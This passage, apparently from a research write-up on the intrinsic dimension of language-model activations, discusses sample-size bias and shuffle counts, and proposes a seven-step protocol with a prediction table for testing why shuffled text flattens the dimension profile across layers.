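A small sample is likely to underestimate the higher dimension of coherent text more than the lower dimension of shuffled text, which would hide part of the flattening. Equal sample sizes do not solve this problem, because both samples can be too small. Repeating the estimates with a quarter and half of the points would show whether the gap between the two dimensions is still changing with sample size.

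Linear measures have a stricter limit, since 1,000 points can vary along at most 999 linear dimensions. The samples Haim and McNamee used would therefore be too small for the 99% count, which can exceed 1,000 in models of that size.

The number of shuffles needed depends on the design. When every sequence gets its own random order, a single point cloud contains thousands of independent shuffles, so another run should change little. When the experiment uses a single prompt or applies the same shuffle to the whole dataset, each run tests only one order. An unusual order could then give a misleading result, so these designs need more shuffles.

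*Structure is in the zoom* (2026) gives an example of how much one order can matter, although it reordered topics, not words. The study added eight topics one at a time to a sample of prompts in Pythia-160M and measured the shift in the participation ratio. With the topics in alphabetical order, the shift was 0.62 at the input layer and 0.15 at the last layer. Averaged over 200 random orders, it was between 0.035 and 0.105. The bias could be much larger or smaller when words are shuffled, but averaging over many orders is an easy precaution.

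### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a new proposal that combines these controls, not an established procedure.

1. Choose at least 10,000 different passages from one genre, all with the same number of model tokens and a full stop at the end. Add the same start token to each.
2. Make four versions of every passage: intact, shuffled, swapped within parts of speech, and both shuffled and swapped. Swap only words that have the same number of tokens. Keep the start token and final full stop in place, and rebuild the intact version with the same software.
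3. Collect fluent but improbable passages from the same genre, with grammar of similar complexity. Match their average surprisal to that of the swapped passages.
4. Before estimating any dimensions, check that the token counts match, remove duplicates, and decide how high a rise must be to count as a peak.
5. Estimate the layer profiles with TwoNN and with GRIDE, using the same range of k for every version. Include vectors from a few tokens before the end as a second check.
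6. Repeat the estimates with 2,500 and 5,000 points, and with at least 20 independent sets of shuffles and swaps.
7. Train two small models that differ only in whether their training text was shuffled, and give both of them shuffled passages.

The table gives the peak height that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the flattening.

| Explanation | Shuffled text with all controls | Swapped text | Improbable text with the same surprisal as swapped text | Shuffled text in a model trained on it |
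|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sentence meaning | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Loss of grammar | Low | High | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar input | Low | Lower than intact text | About the same as swapped text | High |
| Side effects of shuffling, such as different final tokens | High | High | High | High |

More than one explanation may be partly right, so an intermediate result is likely. For the swapped text, researchers could express it as a share of the whole effect:

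(D_intact − D_swapped) / (D_intact − D_shuffled).

If the peak were 40 for intact text, 30 for swapped text and 20 for shuffled text, half of the fall from intact to shuffled text would occur even with the grammar intact. The improbable passages would then show whether lost meaning or unfamiliarity caused that half.
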